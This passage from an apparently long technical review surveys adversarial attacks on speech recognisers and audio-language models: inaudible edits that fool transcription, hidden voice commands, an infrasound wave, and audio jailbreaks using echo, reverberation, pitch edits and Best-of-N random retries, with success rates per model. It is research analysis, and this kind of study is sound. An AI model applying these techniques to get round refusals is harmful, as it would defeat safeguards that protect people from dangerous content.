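To test whether people could still understand the edited speech, Abdullah and colleagues phoned 61 people recruited online, played them a one-minute conversation with some edited passages, and asked them to write down what they heard. With a male voice, 56 of the 61 got the edited speech right, compared with 60 for unedited speech. With a female voice, all 61 got the edited speech right, compared with 60 for unedited speech.

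Listeners' average accuracy was 98% for unedited speech and 90% for edited speech, and a statistical test on the individual scores gave a p-value of 0.024. The researchers had chosen a strict significance level of 0.01 in advance, so they report no significant difference and conclude that the edits do not hinder comprehension. The difference would have been significant at the more common level of 0.05, and failing to reach a strict threshold with 61 people is weak evidence that there is no effect. The listeners also heard a whole conversation and could guess a damaged word from its context, while the recognisers in the main test received single words. A fairer test would give people and machines the same material. The study does show that most people could follow most of the edited speech, which is probably enough for a phone call.

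### Changing what louder sounds already hide

A single loudness threshold only roughly predicts what people notice, because a weak tone can be audible in a quiet moment and a fairly strong one can be inaudible next to a stronger one. Wu and Rajan (2022) base their attack in *Catch Me If You Can* on the second effect, called frequency masking. Their example is a television that drowns out the crickets outside.

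The attack cuts the recording into short frames and measures the strength of each frequency within a frame. It finds the dominant peaks and uses a standard model of human hearing to compute a curve around each one, below which a listener should hear nothing else. The attacker can then change everything under the curve. One variant deletes these hidden components, and another raises them until they just reach the curve. Both keep the original phases. A third variant raises the components and estimates new phases, but this made the speech sound noticeably worse.

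These calculations use only the recording, so the basic attack needs no queries. An optional step silences one frame at a time, sends the result to the recogniser, and limits the changes to frames whose loss alters the transcript. This improves the sound quality, but it would take nearly 100 queries for a three-second clip.

Wu and Rajan tested the attack on DeepSpeech, Sphinx and Google's service, and reran Kenansville for comparison. The table gives their results for 200 recordings from Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. Each cell shows the attack success rate and then the word error rate.

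| Attack | DeepSpeech | Sphinx | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting hidden components | 90%; 0.44 | 90%; 0.50 | 80%; 0.38 |
| Raising hidden components | 90%; 0.44 | 89%; 0.47 | 80%; 0.40 |
| Kenansville | 80%; 0.39 | 77%; 0.44 | 54%; 0.14 |

A recording counts as a success if even one word of its transcript changes, so the word error rate is more informative than the success rate. Kenansville changed more than half of Google's transcripts but only about one word in seven, while the masking attacks changed about two words in five.

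Wu and Rajan say the edited speech has no audible difference from the original, but they did not test this with listeners. They used PESQ, a telephone-industry formula that estimates speech quality on a scale from −0.5 to 4.5. The two masking attacks in the table scored 3.13 and 3.22, about the same as Kenansville at 3.12. Scores above 3 count as good, but an inaudible change should score close to the maximum. The scores may be lower because the frames last 128 milliseconds, longer than many speech sounds, so a change that a loud vowel should hide can spill over into a quieter consonant beside it. The optional frame selection raised the scores to 4.29 and 3.93 and still changed at least 74% of transcripts on every system.

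### One file against several recognisers

A dissident on the phone can't send test queries to the government's recogniser, so the attack has to work on a system it wasn't made for. Abdullah and colleagues estimated how often attacks would transfer this way, without testing the files made for one recogniser on another. For each recogniser, they averaged the distortion of the successful attacks, then counted how many files made for a different recogniser had at least that much distortion. By this estimate, files made for Google's phone model would fool the other four systems 42% to 87% of the time, compared with 3% to 31% for files made for DeepSpeech.

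The advice to prepare the recording on the toughest recogniser available is sensible. However, the percentages rest on the assumption that the amount of distortion alone decides whether an attack works, but two recognisers can easily depend on different components. A more direct experiment sent successful files over a mobile network to an iPhone and then back to the recognisers. Many still worked, and the version based on pure tones survived better than the other.

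The results table from Wu and Rajan is stronger evidence for transfer. Without frame selection, their edits depend only on the recording, so all three recognisers received the same edited clips, and each made errors on at least 80% of them. In the same comparison, audio optimised against DeepSpeech by a gradient attack changed only 33% of Google's transcripts. Signal-processing edits probably transfer better because recognisers share feature extraction.

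### Tests on stronger recognisers

The recognisers of 2019 made many mistakes even on ordinary speech, and later systems have proved harder to fool. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) tested the tone-based version of Kenansville on seven recognisers, using clean audiobook speech. Several of the recognisers were built on wav2vec 2.0, a network that learns from unlabelled speech before it is trained to transcribe. Word error rates barely rose when the attack removed less than 1% of the recording's power. Larger cuts caused more errors, but people could easily hear the damage.

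In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) report word error rates for seven recognisers in four languages. They applied the cut at three strengths, removing roughly 0.3%, 3% or 10% of the recording's power. The table shows the rates in percent. The rates for unedited recordings come from the full test sets, and the others from 100 recordings each.

| Recogniser | Unedited | Light cut | Medium cut | Heavy cut |
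|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Italian | 17.8 | 21.0 | 46.4 | 73.2 |
| LSTM, English | 4.2 | 7.3 | 21.0 | 49.9 |
| LSTM with language model, English | 2.9 | 5.3 | 19.9 | 49.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0, Mandarin | 5.1 | 5.1 | 22.0 | 62.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0, German | 10.3 | 10.6 | 26.7 | 49.3 |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 6.2 | 8.5 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Transformer with language model, English | 2.2 | 4.0 | 13.7 | 40.7 |

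(LSTMs are an older kind of network for sequences, and Transformers are the kind that most current language models use.)

The light cut barely affects the two wav2vec systems and adds about two to three points to the others. Pizarro and colleagues consider only the heavy cut a threat, and it is far from subtle. Averaged over short segments of the English recordings, the removed sound has nearly three quarters of the original's power. The figure is this high because a cut that looks small over the whole clip falls mostly on its quieter parts.

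The original result of 85% or more is compatible with these figures. A recogniser has no context for correcting an error in a single word, and the 2019 attack searched for the best threshold for each word, while the later tests applied the same strength to every recording. Olivier and Raj noticed that the speech in the published Kenansville samples had lower quality than their own test material. They suspect that the attack works best on recordings that are already hard to recognise. A tapped phone call may well be such a recording, so the results on clean audiobooks may understate how well the attack works for its original purpose.

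The 2023 figures appear to be the most recent, and there seem to be no published tests of Kenansville, frequency masking or the hidden commands described below on recognisers from 2025 and 2026. Neither of the two later studies tested Whisper, whose training data covers far more varied recording conditions than audiobooks do.

### Commands that sound like noise

To hide a command such as "open the door" from people, an attacker starts with a clear recording of it and distorts the recording as much as possible without changing the voice assistant's transcript. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, do this with four signal operations, alone or in combination.

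Two of them exploit the missing phase in a recogniser's features. A Fourier transform describes each frequency by a complex number a + bi, and the recogniser keeps only its magnitude,

√(a² + b²).

Many numbers have the same magnitude. For example, 3 + 4i, −4 + 3i and 5 all have a magnitude of 5. Random phase generation replaces each number with a random one of equal magnitude and converts the result back into sound. This changes the waveform considerably, but a recogniser that analyses the same stretch of sound would compute the same features.

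Time-domain inversion achieves a similar result without a Fourier transform. It cuts the waveform into very short windows and reverses each one without changing their order. Reversing a window changes the phases of its frequencies but not their magnitudes. It also makes the waveform jump at every boundary between windows, which people hear as harsh noise.

In both cases the match is exact only if the attacker's windows coincide with the recogniser's. In practice the recogniser's windows are much longer than the reversed windows and start at different points, so its features change somewhat. Time-domain inversion still worked and was the more reliable of the two. Random phase generation depends more on details of the recogniser's Fourier transform that the attacker does not know. Shorter windows made the speech harder for people to understand, but eventually the recognisers failed too.

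The third operation adds loud tones above the range of speech. Listeners find them distracting or even painful, but the recogniser filters them out before transcription. The fourth operation speeds up the command as much as possible while the recogniser can still transcribe it. The added tones exploit a difference in which frequencies people hear and machines use, and the higher speed exploits a difference in how fast they can process speech. Neither operation relies on phase.

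Abdullah and colleagues tested ten speech recognisers and two speaker-recognition services, including seven commercial products from companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM. They report a 100% success rate for every phrase, meaning that at least one edited version of the phrase worked on each system they tried it on. In a batch of 20 versions per phrase, about 80% worked. For the commercial systems, they found a working version in fewer than ten queries. Because the attacker chooses the version after seeing the transcripts, these results show that the method works on many systems, but not that a single file works on all of them.

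The researchers also played the most distorted versions through a loudspeaker to a microphone about 30 centimetres away. The five commercial recognisers tested still transcribed 16 of 20 commands perfectly. Google's and Microsoft's systems each recognised all four of its commands, and Wit recognised two of four. Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, failed on these versions and succeeded only with less distorted ones.

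The speaker-recognition services, both from Microsoft, accepted the edited audio as the original speaker's voice in every case. The explanation predicts this, since the operations preserve the magnitudes that identify a voice. The threat is limited because the attacker must already have a recording of the victim, and for the service that checks a fixed phrase, the victim must have spoken that phrase. The edit only hides the replay from bystanders.

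The study's largest gap is that the researchers ran no listening test. They argue from known facts about hearing that people cannot understand the commands, and they published samples for readers to judge. They dismissed a small survey of their own as likely to yield only anecdotes. Their argument is plausible, but the commands stay hidden only if people fail to understand them, and a bystander who half expects a command may recognise more than the theory suggests. Noise followed by a door unlocking is also suspicious, even to someone who doesn't understand the command.

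Whisper and many current audio-language models still take log-mel spectrograms as input, so the loss of phase that these commands exploit remains. Recent work on hidden commands has mostly used other methods. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) sends commands to speech-driven language models at near-ultrasonic frequencies, but it also optimises the wording by adding a computed suffix to the request, so it needs more than signal processing.

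### An inaudible wave that confuses audio-language models

The newest attack of this kind targets large audio-language models and returns to the first aim, speech that people can understand but machines can't. In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (August 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues added a wave between 5 and 20 hertz, below the usual range of human hearing, to recordings of speech, music and everyday sounds. They used the same wave for every recording and model.

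The wave switches on and off at regular intervals and jumps between several low frequencies while it is on. The order of the jumps imitates how the balance of high and low frequencies changes in ordinary speech. To choose how long the wave stays on each time, the researchers ran speech through one open model, Qwen2.5-Omni, and examined its attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of the input influences the others.

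This makes the attack borderline black-box. It uses no gradients and sends no queries to the target, but it does use the internals of a surrogate model, Qwen2.5-Omni, which is also one of the six models tested. This advantage seems to matter little in practice. Estimates of the length from four models and four datasets were within 1.5 seconds of each other, so an attacker could probably have guessed a suitable value.

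The table shows accuracy before and after adding the wave, on 100 recordings for naming a speaker's emotion and 300 for answering questions about audio.

| Model | Emotion | Audio questions |
|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio 2 Mini | 75% → 8% | 70.0% → 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47% → 8% | 73.3% → 61.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 40% → 12% | 73.7% → 58.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 29% → 8% | 74.7% → 59.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 18% → 10% | 71.7% → 60.3% |
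| GPT-audio-mini | 9% → 0% | 61.0% → 50.0% |

The most notable result is the 67-point drop for Step-Audio 2 Mini. The emotion recordings cover eight emotions, so random guessing would score about 12.5%, and with the wave every model scored at or below that level. GPT-audio-mini was already below it on clean recordings, so its drop means little. On the audio questions, scores fell most for speech, by an average of 21.5 points, compared with 9.3 for everyday sounds and 8.5 for music. The wave also raised word error rates in speech recognition and, on all six models, gave the lowest English-to-Chinese translation scores of any attack compared.

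The wave was no better than ordinary noise at lowering accuracy on the audio questions. It lowered accuracy by an average of 1.2 points more than random noise of the same energy, which was not a statistically significant difference. The difference was also not significant for recorded natural, mechanical and human noise.

People do not notice the wave, which sets it apart from the other attacks. In a listening test, 112 student volunteers rated how noticeable the noise was, from 1 (imperceptible) to 7 (highly noticeable). Recordings with the wave averaged 1.33 and clean recordings 1.17, while no other attack scored below 3.75. The volunteers used ordinary headphones or loudspeakers, which reproduce very little sound below 20 hertz. The test therefore shows that the edited file sounds clean on normal equipment, but not whether people would notice a powerful low-frequency source in the room.

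Zhang and colleagues have the second case in mind, where an attacker plays the wave while someone talks to a device. But they only simulated this, by adding the wave to the digital recording. A real attack would need a special loudspeaker, and many microphones weaken such low frequencies before the sound reaches the model. An attacker who edits a file avoids both problems. However, the paper gives the wave's strength without a unit, so it is hard to tell how powerful the wave is compared with the speech.

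The researchers varied the design of the wave on Qwen3-Omni. Making the wave stronger, or active for more of the time, did more damage up to a point and then little more. Active stretches shorter than the chosen length had no effect, and much longer ones did no further damage. The varying frequencies did more damage to emotion naming and translation than a single steady tone, a smooth sweep or random noise. The researchers conclude that the structure of the wave matters as well as its energy. The evidence for this is weak, at least in the comparison with noise. In the main results for Qwen3-Omni, emotion accuracy was 8% with the wave and 12% with random noise, a difference of four recordings, and the noise did slightly more damage than the wave on the audio questions.

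A wave this low in frequency lies below almost all the energy in speech, so it is not obvious why it affects a model at all. Zhang and colleagues found that the models' attention to the audio fell and the probability of the right answer dropped sharply, but they do not claim to have established the cause. One possibility is the 80-decibel floor in Whisper's feature extraction, which other models have adopted. A very strong wave would raise this floor and erase quiet details of the speech. A second possible cause is that some of the wave's energy leaks into neighbouring frequency bands, because a 25-millisecond window holds at most half a cycle. If either explanation is right, filtering out the lowest frequencies before feature extraction should prevent most of the damage.

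### Why the attacker cannot choose the words

None of these attacks can make a model output a sentence of the attacker's choice when the recording says something else. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues say that Kenansville cannot produce chosen words or a chosen speaker. There are too few possible edits. Moving the threshold through all 24,000 tones of the example clip gives at most about 24,000 different recordings, while a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10³² eight-word sentences. Most of the edited recordings will be transcribed as the original sentence or a damaged version of it, and the chance that one of them will be transcribed as "leave the back door open for the courier" is practically zero.

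Frequency masking could in principle give attackers more control, because they could set each hidden component separately. But an attacker who sees only transcripts learns very little about which of the thousands of components to change, or in which direction. Wu and Rajan avoid this problem by treating all hidden components alike, which causes errors but doesn't control what they are. The low-frequency wave likewise makes wrong answers more likely without determining which one the model gives.

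A hidden-command attack makes a device carry out the command the attacker chose, but the attacker has to start with a recording of that command. The edit makes the recording hard for people to understand while leaving the machine's transcript unchanged, so it cannot turn "please turn off the lights" into "open the door".

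## A single edit applied to a spoken harmful request

An edited recording of a harmful request can get a harmful answer for two reasons. The model may refuse spoken requests less often than written ones, or the edit itself may have weakened the refusal. If p is the attack success rate under each condition, then

p(edited) − p(text) = [p(unedited speech) − p(text)] + [p(edited) − p(unedited speech)].

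The first bracket is the effect of speech and the second is the effect of the edit. Some of the most striking published figures compare edited speech with text, so they include both effects.

### The effect of speech alone

In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) sent 350 harmful questions to five audio-language models in three forms: plain text, text inside a prompt that asks for detailed steps, and synthetic speech with the same prompt. The table gives the share of all attempts that produced a harmful answer.

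| Model | Plain text | Text with prompt | Speech with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 7.5% | 19.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.6% | 10.9% | 28.1% |
| SALMONN-7B | 24.0% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| SALMONN-13B | 38.9% | 62.6% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The middle column is needed because asking for detailed steps already makes the model more likely to comply. For SALMONN-7B, an open model from 2023, the prompt accounts for 26 points of the 28-percentage-point difference between plain text and speech. For Qwen-Audio, speech accounts for 37 of the 49 points.

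Other studies found smaller effects. Across the 12 models that Peng and colleagues tested, the average was 17.0% for text and 21.5% for speech, but the models differed greatly. LLaMA-Omni rose from 9.6% for text to 58.9% for speech, while Spirit LM fell from 56.1% to 27.2%, probably because it understands speech poorly. GPT-4o-Audio rose from 0.8% to 3.3%. Recordings by six volunteers gave almost the same average as synthetic speech. Roh and colleagues found no increase for English (2.4% for text and 2.0% for speech), but German rose from 3.9% to 12.3%.

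Even the rate for unedited English speech varies widely between studies. For Qwen2-Audio, Roh and colleagues found 1.9%, Peng and colleagues 7.3%, Cheng and colleagues 16.8% and Yang and colleagues 28.1%. The judge is unlikely to be the main cause, because the studies with the lowest and highest rates both used Llama Guard 3. But the studies used different requests and different text alongside the audio. Feng and colleagues consider the settings of existing studies too different for direct comparison. It is therefore safer to use the change from the unedited rate within one study than the rate itself.

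### Fifteen signal edits on nine models

For Jailbreak-AudioBench, Cheng and colleagues made 20 edited versions of each of 4,700 spoken requests and sent each version once. The seven kinds of edit are emphasis, speed, intonation, pitch, background noise, celebrity accents and emotions. Accents and emotions change the delivery, so the table covers only the 15 edits of the other five kinds. Its results are for the 2,497 openly harmful requests, or a sample of 262 for GPT-4o-Audio, which was expensive to test. The last two columns give the lowest and highest change from any of the 15 edits, in percentage points.

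| Model | Unedited speech | Lowest change | Highest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 47.5% | −13.6 | +2.8 |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4% | −27.6 | +21.4 |
| SALMONN-13B | 31.3% | −22.9 | +28.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 18.2% | −4.3 | +7.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% | −7.7 | +1.1 |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1% | −13.6 | +0.2 |
| R1-AQA | 12.6% | −2.2 | +4.7 |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7% | −0.5 | +5.6 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7% | 0.0 | +1.5 |

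The last column overstates the attack's success for an attacker who sends only one version, because that attacker has to choose the edit in advance. On Qwen2-Audio and SpeechGPT, 14 of the 15 edits lowered the attack success rate below that of the unedited recording.

The two SALMONN models are the exception. Making one stretch of the recording louder raised their rates by 14 to 21 points, and background noise raised them by 7 to 29. The paper gives the signal-to-noise ratio as −30 decibels, which would make the noise a thousand times as powerful as the speech, but the models still answered many of the requests, so the noise was probably 30 decibels weaker than the speech. The two sizes of SALMONN sometimes reacted in opposite ways. Faster speech raised the smaller model's rate by 14.3 points and lowered the larger model's by 22.9. Raising the pitch in steps cut the smaller model's rate by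 at least 25 points, while the larger model's rate changed by between −1.0 and +11.7. An attacker therefore could not rely on an edit that worked on one model to work on the other.

It is also unclear how many of SALMONN's extra successes came from overcoming a refusal. The model builds on Vicuna, a language model without safety training. Yang and colleagues found that SALMONN-7B starts its harmful and harmless answers in much the same way, and that its answers often escape being judged harmful only because they are irrelevant. In a test by Peng and colleagues, SALMONN-13B chose the right option for 2.6% of spoken four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%, so it evidently often fails to give a usable answer. Jailbreak-AudioBench counts an attack as successful only if the answer is harmful and longer than 50 words. An edit that makes SALMONN write longer or more relevant answers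 would therefore raise the attack success rate, even if the model refuses as often as before.

Cheng and colleagues also tested 2,203 requests whose harmful purpose is less explicit. The increases were smaller, at most 5.9 points for SALMONN-7B and 9.2 for SALMONN-13B.

### GPT-4o-Audio and the limits of the judge

The percentages for GPT-4o-Audio represent very few answers. Two of the 262 unedited requests succeeded, and the best signal edits added four more. On a sample of 237 less explicit requests, the best edit again raised the number from two to six. This increase of just under 1.7 percentage points is the largest for this model.

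Four extra successes are weak evidence that the edit has an effect. In the most favourable case, four requests that had failed succeeded after the edit, and none that had succeeded failed. If each of these four changes were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. With 15 edits to choose from, a result like this is unsurprising even if none of them has any effect.

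The choice of judge can affect the success count as much as an edit does. Llama Guard 3 classified two of GPT-4o-Audio's answers to the unedited requests as successes, while three volunteers counted five, three and six. The most lenient volunteer's count was four higher than Llama Guard 3's, and the best edit also added four. For VITA-1.5, the volunteers counted 14 to 19 successes and Llama Guard 3 only nine. The effect of edits on SALMONN-7B depends less on the judge, since the volunteers' counts were only 2 to 4 points above Llama Guard 3's, while edits added up to 21 points.

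The same researchers also combined edits, making 32 versions of each of the 262 requests. Every version changed the emphasis, speed, background noise, and accent or emotion. A request counted as a success if any version worked. This raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o-Audio from 0.7% to 8.4%, or from two requests to 22. The rate on Qwen2-Audio rose from 13.3% to 48.8%, although nearly every edit had lowered it when applied alone.

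These figures mix the effect of combining edits with the effect of trying 32 times. If each try had GPT-4o-Audio's unedited success rate of 2 in 262, and the tries were independent, then

1 − (1 − 2/262)³² ≈ 0.22,

so about 22% of the requests would succeed at least once. That is well above the 8.4% that the researchers measured. Real tries are not independent, but the rise still does not show that any combination works better than the unedited recording. To find out, the researchers would have had to send the unedited recording 32 times as well.

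### The same edits in a second benchmark

Peng and colleagues applied 18 versions of these edits, including accents, to 246 requests. They do not state how they combined the 18 results into one figure. They most likely counted a request as a success if any version worked, since they scored two other attacks with several versions that way. The success rate for Qwen2-Audio also rose by 27 points, which would be hard to explain as an average because almost every edit had lowered the rate in Jailbreak-AudioBench.

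| Model | Unedited speech | With edits |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9% | 97.6% |
| SALMONN-13B | 38.6% | 92.3% |
| VITA-1.5 | 14.6% | 58.1% |
| Freeze-Omni | 13.0% | 32.1% |
| DiVA | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.3% | 5.7% |

If that reading is right, the last column is an upper limit for any single edit, because one version of a recording cannot succeed on more requests than all 18 versions combined. On GPT-4o-Audio (December 2024), any single edit would have succeeded on at most 14 of the 246 requests, compared with eight for the unedited recordings. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the limit would be 23 requests, compared with 14 for the unedited recordings.

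DiVA, an open model, resisted the edits almost as well as the two commercial models. Qwen2-Audio, also open, rarely complied with the unedited speech. The models therefore don't divide simply into safe commercial ones and unsafe open ones. Qwen2-Audio and DiVA refused about equally often before the edits, but Qwen2-Audio complied far more often across the 18 versions.

### Echo and reverberation

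Roh and colleagues tested five open models that already had high refusal rates: Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, MERaLiON, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Ultravox. They used 520 harmful instructions from the widely used AdvBench collection and had Llama Guard 3 judge the answers. The English averages over the five models are as follows.

| Edit | Unsafe answers | Change in points | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | – | – |
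| Whisper effect | 2.2% | +0.1 | 0.09 |
| Echo | 2.5% | +0.5 | 0.09 |
| Guitar reverberation | 17.6% | +15.6 | 0.16 |
| Room reverberation | 25.6% | +23.6 | 0.38 |
| Railway reverberation | 28.4% | +26.4 | 0.48 |

A single echo and the whisper effect had almost no effect on English requests. The three reverberations had large effects, but the two strongest also made the recogniser lose more than a third of the words. Some of the rise may therefore come from requests that no longer reached the models intact.

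With guitar reverberation, the recogniser still got roughly five words in six right, yet unsafe answers became almost nine times as common as for unedited speech. This suggests that fairly mild distortion can weaken refusals in these models. However, the researchers checked the judge by hand only on answers to speech with an echo, and their published check covers five languages but not English.

An echo had a much larger effect in the other languages, raising the rate of unsafe answers by an average of 14 points across French, Spanish, German, Italian and Portuguese. Misrecognised words do not explain this well. With an echo, the recogniser's error rate was lower in Spanish (0.05) than in English (0.09), but unsafe answers to the Spanish requests rose by 12.9 points. Roh and colleagues suggest that the models had less safety training in these languages, which fits the pattern. They also varied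 the loudness of the echo in German. All five models gave more unsafe answers with the loudest echo than with the faintest. Qwen2-Audio's rate rose from 17.5% to 40.4%, compared with 9.7% for unedited speech.

The whisper results for languages other than English are less trustworthy. For Spanish, four of the five models have the same rates under the whisper effect as under railway reverberation, to two decimal places. Several German and Italian entries also match those for other edits. These matches are probably copying errors, so the large average rise for whispering in these languages may not be real.

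### Meaningless sound next to a written request

A model's refusals can change even when the audio contains no request. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues sent harmful questions as text and attached 2 to 14 seconds of silence or random noise. They tested the four open models and counted a question as a success if any of five attempts produced a harmful answer.

The largest shift was 32.58 percentage points, on Qwen-Audio. Its rate for text alone was 19.7%, so the shift must have been an increase, to about 52%. Random noise affected all four models, while silence affected mainly the two Qwen models. The effect also varied with the length of the clip, so choosing the best of several lengths again favours the attacker.

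This shows that adding sound can make these models less likely to refuse, whatever the sound contains. It is not strictly an edit attack, because the harmful words are not in the audio. It also complicates the comparison between text and speech. Six of the models that Peng and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o-Audio, require an audio input, so the researchers added one second of silence to the written requests. Their text baseline for these models therefore includes meaningless audio.

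The finding seems to depend on the model. *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (2026) includes an appendix on failed experiments that combined written jailbreak prompts with silence or random noise. On Qwen2-Audio, noise made the prompts more successful, and longer clips worked better. On Gemini, neither silence nor noise had any effect. The researchers suspected they had chosen the wrong combinations of prompt and sound, and spent a lot of time trying to craft a better one by hand for each model. The appendix gives no success rates for these trials.

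### Why one study reports 75%

The highest success rates for a single edit on commercial models come from the security company Enkrypt AI. In *Beyond Text* (October 2025), Kumar, Jena and colleagues tested the October 2024 version of GPT-4o-Audio, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They turned written requests into synthetic speech, then changed its speed, pitch or volume, added an echo, or combined several edits.

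Adding an echo to 100 spoken requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics gave an attack success rate of 75% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74% on GPT-4o-Audio. Changing the pitch or volume worked about as well. On 60 general harmful requests, however, most edits had success rates below 10%.

Kumar and colleagues contrast the 74% with a rate of 0% for the same requests as text. That 0% apparently comes from another version of GPT-4o, which they tested on images and text. They also report unedited speech, which succeeded on 25% of the technical requests for GPT-4o-Audio and 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the formula from the start of this section, the 74 points for GPT-4o-Audio split into

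74 − 0 = (25 − 0) + (74 − 25),

or 25 points for speech and 49 for the echo. The choice of baseline therefore explains about a third of the headline figure. The remaining 49 points are still far more than any single edit added on this model in Jailbreak-AudioBench, and too many to be chance in a sample of 100.

The choice of requests explains more of the disagreement between studies. The general set comes from published benchmarks, as do the requests in the other studies, and edits to such requests rarely get past the commercial models in any of these studies. The models, edits and judge were the same for the general and technical sets, so the difference in results must come from something about the technical requests.

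The researchers had an uncensored language model write harmful texts, then extracted requests from them in nine styles. One style is a direct question. Others wrap the request in a fictional scenario, a role-play, a story or a coding task, which are well-known ways of getting around refusals. Many of the recordings therefore contained a jailbreak in their wording before anyone edited the sound. This wording may explain why a quarter of the unedited recordings succeeded on GPT-4o-Audio.

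Requests like these may be close to a model's threshold for refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever its estimate of harm is above 0.5, and an echo lowers every estimate by 0.1. The model still refuses a blunt request that it rated 0.9, but it answers a disguised one that it rated 0.55. The same small edit would then have almost no effect on AdvBench and a large effect on the Enkrypt set. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it.

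The judge, GPT-4.1, could add to the difference. It sorted each answer into one of 12 categories and then decided whether it was inappropriate. Kumar and colleagues give the breakdown by category only for Llama 4 Scout, which they attacked with images. In about half of the successful attacks on that model (155 of 305), the answer gave instructions with a warning. For technical subjects, such an answer could be anything from a real recipe to textbook chemistry with a safety notice, and a judge can easily mark the second kind as inappropriate when it isn't. A judge this strict would also raise the rate for unedited speech, so its strictness could produce the 49-point difference only if the echo made the models give more of these borderline answers, such as general lectures in place of refusals.

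The results differed again on a third set of 30 written scenarios about child sexual exploitation. Some edits succeeded on more than half of the requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the rates for the other two models stayed below 25%. Each request changes the rate by more than three points, but the difference between the models is too large to come from one or two answers. This difference suggests that a company's safety training can have gaps in particular subjects that a test on general requests would miss.

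Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the echo. Roh and colleagues tested it only on open models, and neither Cheng and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues included it. To find out how much of the 74% depends on the requests, researchers could send AdvBench requests with the Enkrypt echo to the same version of GPT-4o-Audio and have two judges score the answers to both sets of requests.

### Which models a single edit affects

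On commercial models, a single signal edit adds at most a few percentage points to the success rate of openly harmful requests in English. In 2026, Qian and Li found similarly low rates on GPT-4o. Control recordings that preserved the transcript succeeded 1.5% to 2.1% of the time, while a change of delivery succeeded for 15 of 95 requests. Edits often have large effects on open models that have little safety training or understand speech poorly, but it is hard to predict whether they will raise or lower the success rate. Heavy reverberation, languages other than English and requests with a disguised purpose can make an edit more effective, even on models that otherwise refuse reliably.

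Most of this evidence is about old models. The GPT-4o-Audio versions tested date from late 2024, and most of the open models date from 2023 to early 2025. Gemini 2.5 is the newest family, and the only published single-edit results for it in this section come from Enkrypt. OpenAI and Google have since released new voice models, including GPT-Live and Gemini 3.8 Live, but there seem to be no published tests of this kind on them. Newer models may have had more safety training on speech, but the Enkrypt results are a reason not to assume that this training covers every subject equally well.

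## Random edits tried many times

A single edit rarely gets past a commercial model, but an attacker who can send thousands of recordings needs only one of them to work. For example, if each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Best-of-N is an attack based on this arithmetic. Hughes and colleagues published it in December 2024 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They developed it while testing audio models, on which no single edit had raised the attack success rate by more than about five percentage points.

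### How Best-of-N works

The attack sends randomly edited versions of one recording until a judge (GPT-4o with a grading prompt) finds an answer harmful or the attack reaches its query limit. Each attempt uses six new random numbers to set the speed, the pitch, the volume, and the loudness of an added noise, a piece of music and a background voice. The program always applies the six edits in the same order. The attack does not use the results of earlier attempts, including which edits came close, so an attacker can run many attempts in parallel.

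Even a judge that wrongly flagged only one refusal in 1,000 would have a more than 99.9% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 7,200 refusals. Hughes and colleagues therefore ignored answers of 50 words or fewer, answers that mostly repeated the request, and answers in which the model was trying to decode a garbled message. They then read every answer that the judge still flagged.

This checking can also make the attack look slightly weaker than it is. The search stops once an answer is flagged, so if a person later rejects that answer, the request counts as a failure even though a real attacker would have had attempts left.

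The audio test used recordings of people reading aloud 159 direct requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. With up to 7,200 attempts per request, a full run could take about 1.14 million queries per model. The researchers limited answers to 200 tokens and switched off the optional safety filter in Gemini's developer interface, since an attacker would do the same. The table shows the attack success rates for spoken and written requests, with the same limit on attempts. The text version of the attack scrambles letters and changes capitalization and individual characters.

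| Model | Spoken requests | Written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-4o (Realtime interface for speech) | 71% | 87% |
| DiVA | 87% | – |

Both Gemini models were more vulnerable to edited speech than to edited text, while GPT-4o was more vulnerable to edited text. The comparison is rough because there is no common scale for the strength of a pitch shift and a scrambled word.

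Hughes and colleagues give dollar costs only for text. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts cost about $9 and succeeded on about half of the requests, while 7,200 attempts cost about $624. Audio was expensive enough that they skipped a follow-up experiment on the Realtime interface that would have combined the edits with optimised spoken prefixes.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

The figure of 64% after 20 attempts assumes that every request is equally hard. Suppose half of the requests have a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none. The average chance per attempt is still 5%, but after 20 attempts the attack has succeeded on 88% of the first half and none of the second. That is 44% overall, and further attempts can't raise the total above 50%.

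Real requests differ even more. Within a run of Best-of-N, the number of attempts before the first success was spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about as many requests fell between the 10th and the 100th attempt as between the 100th and the 1,000th. Hughes and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the resulting curve for many models:

−log S = a · N^(−b),

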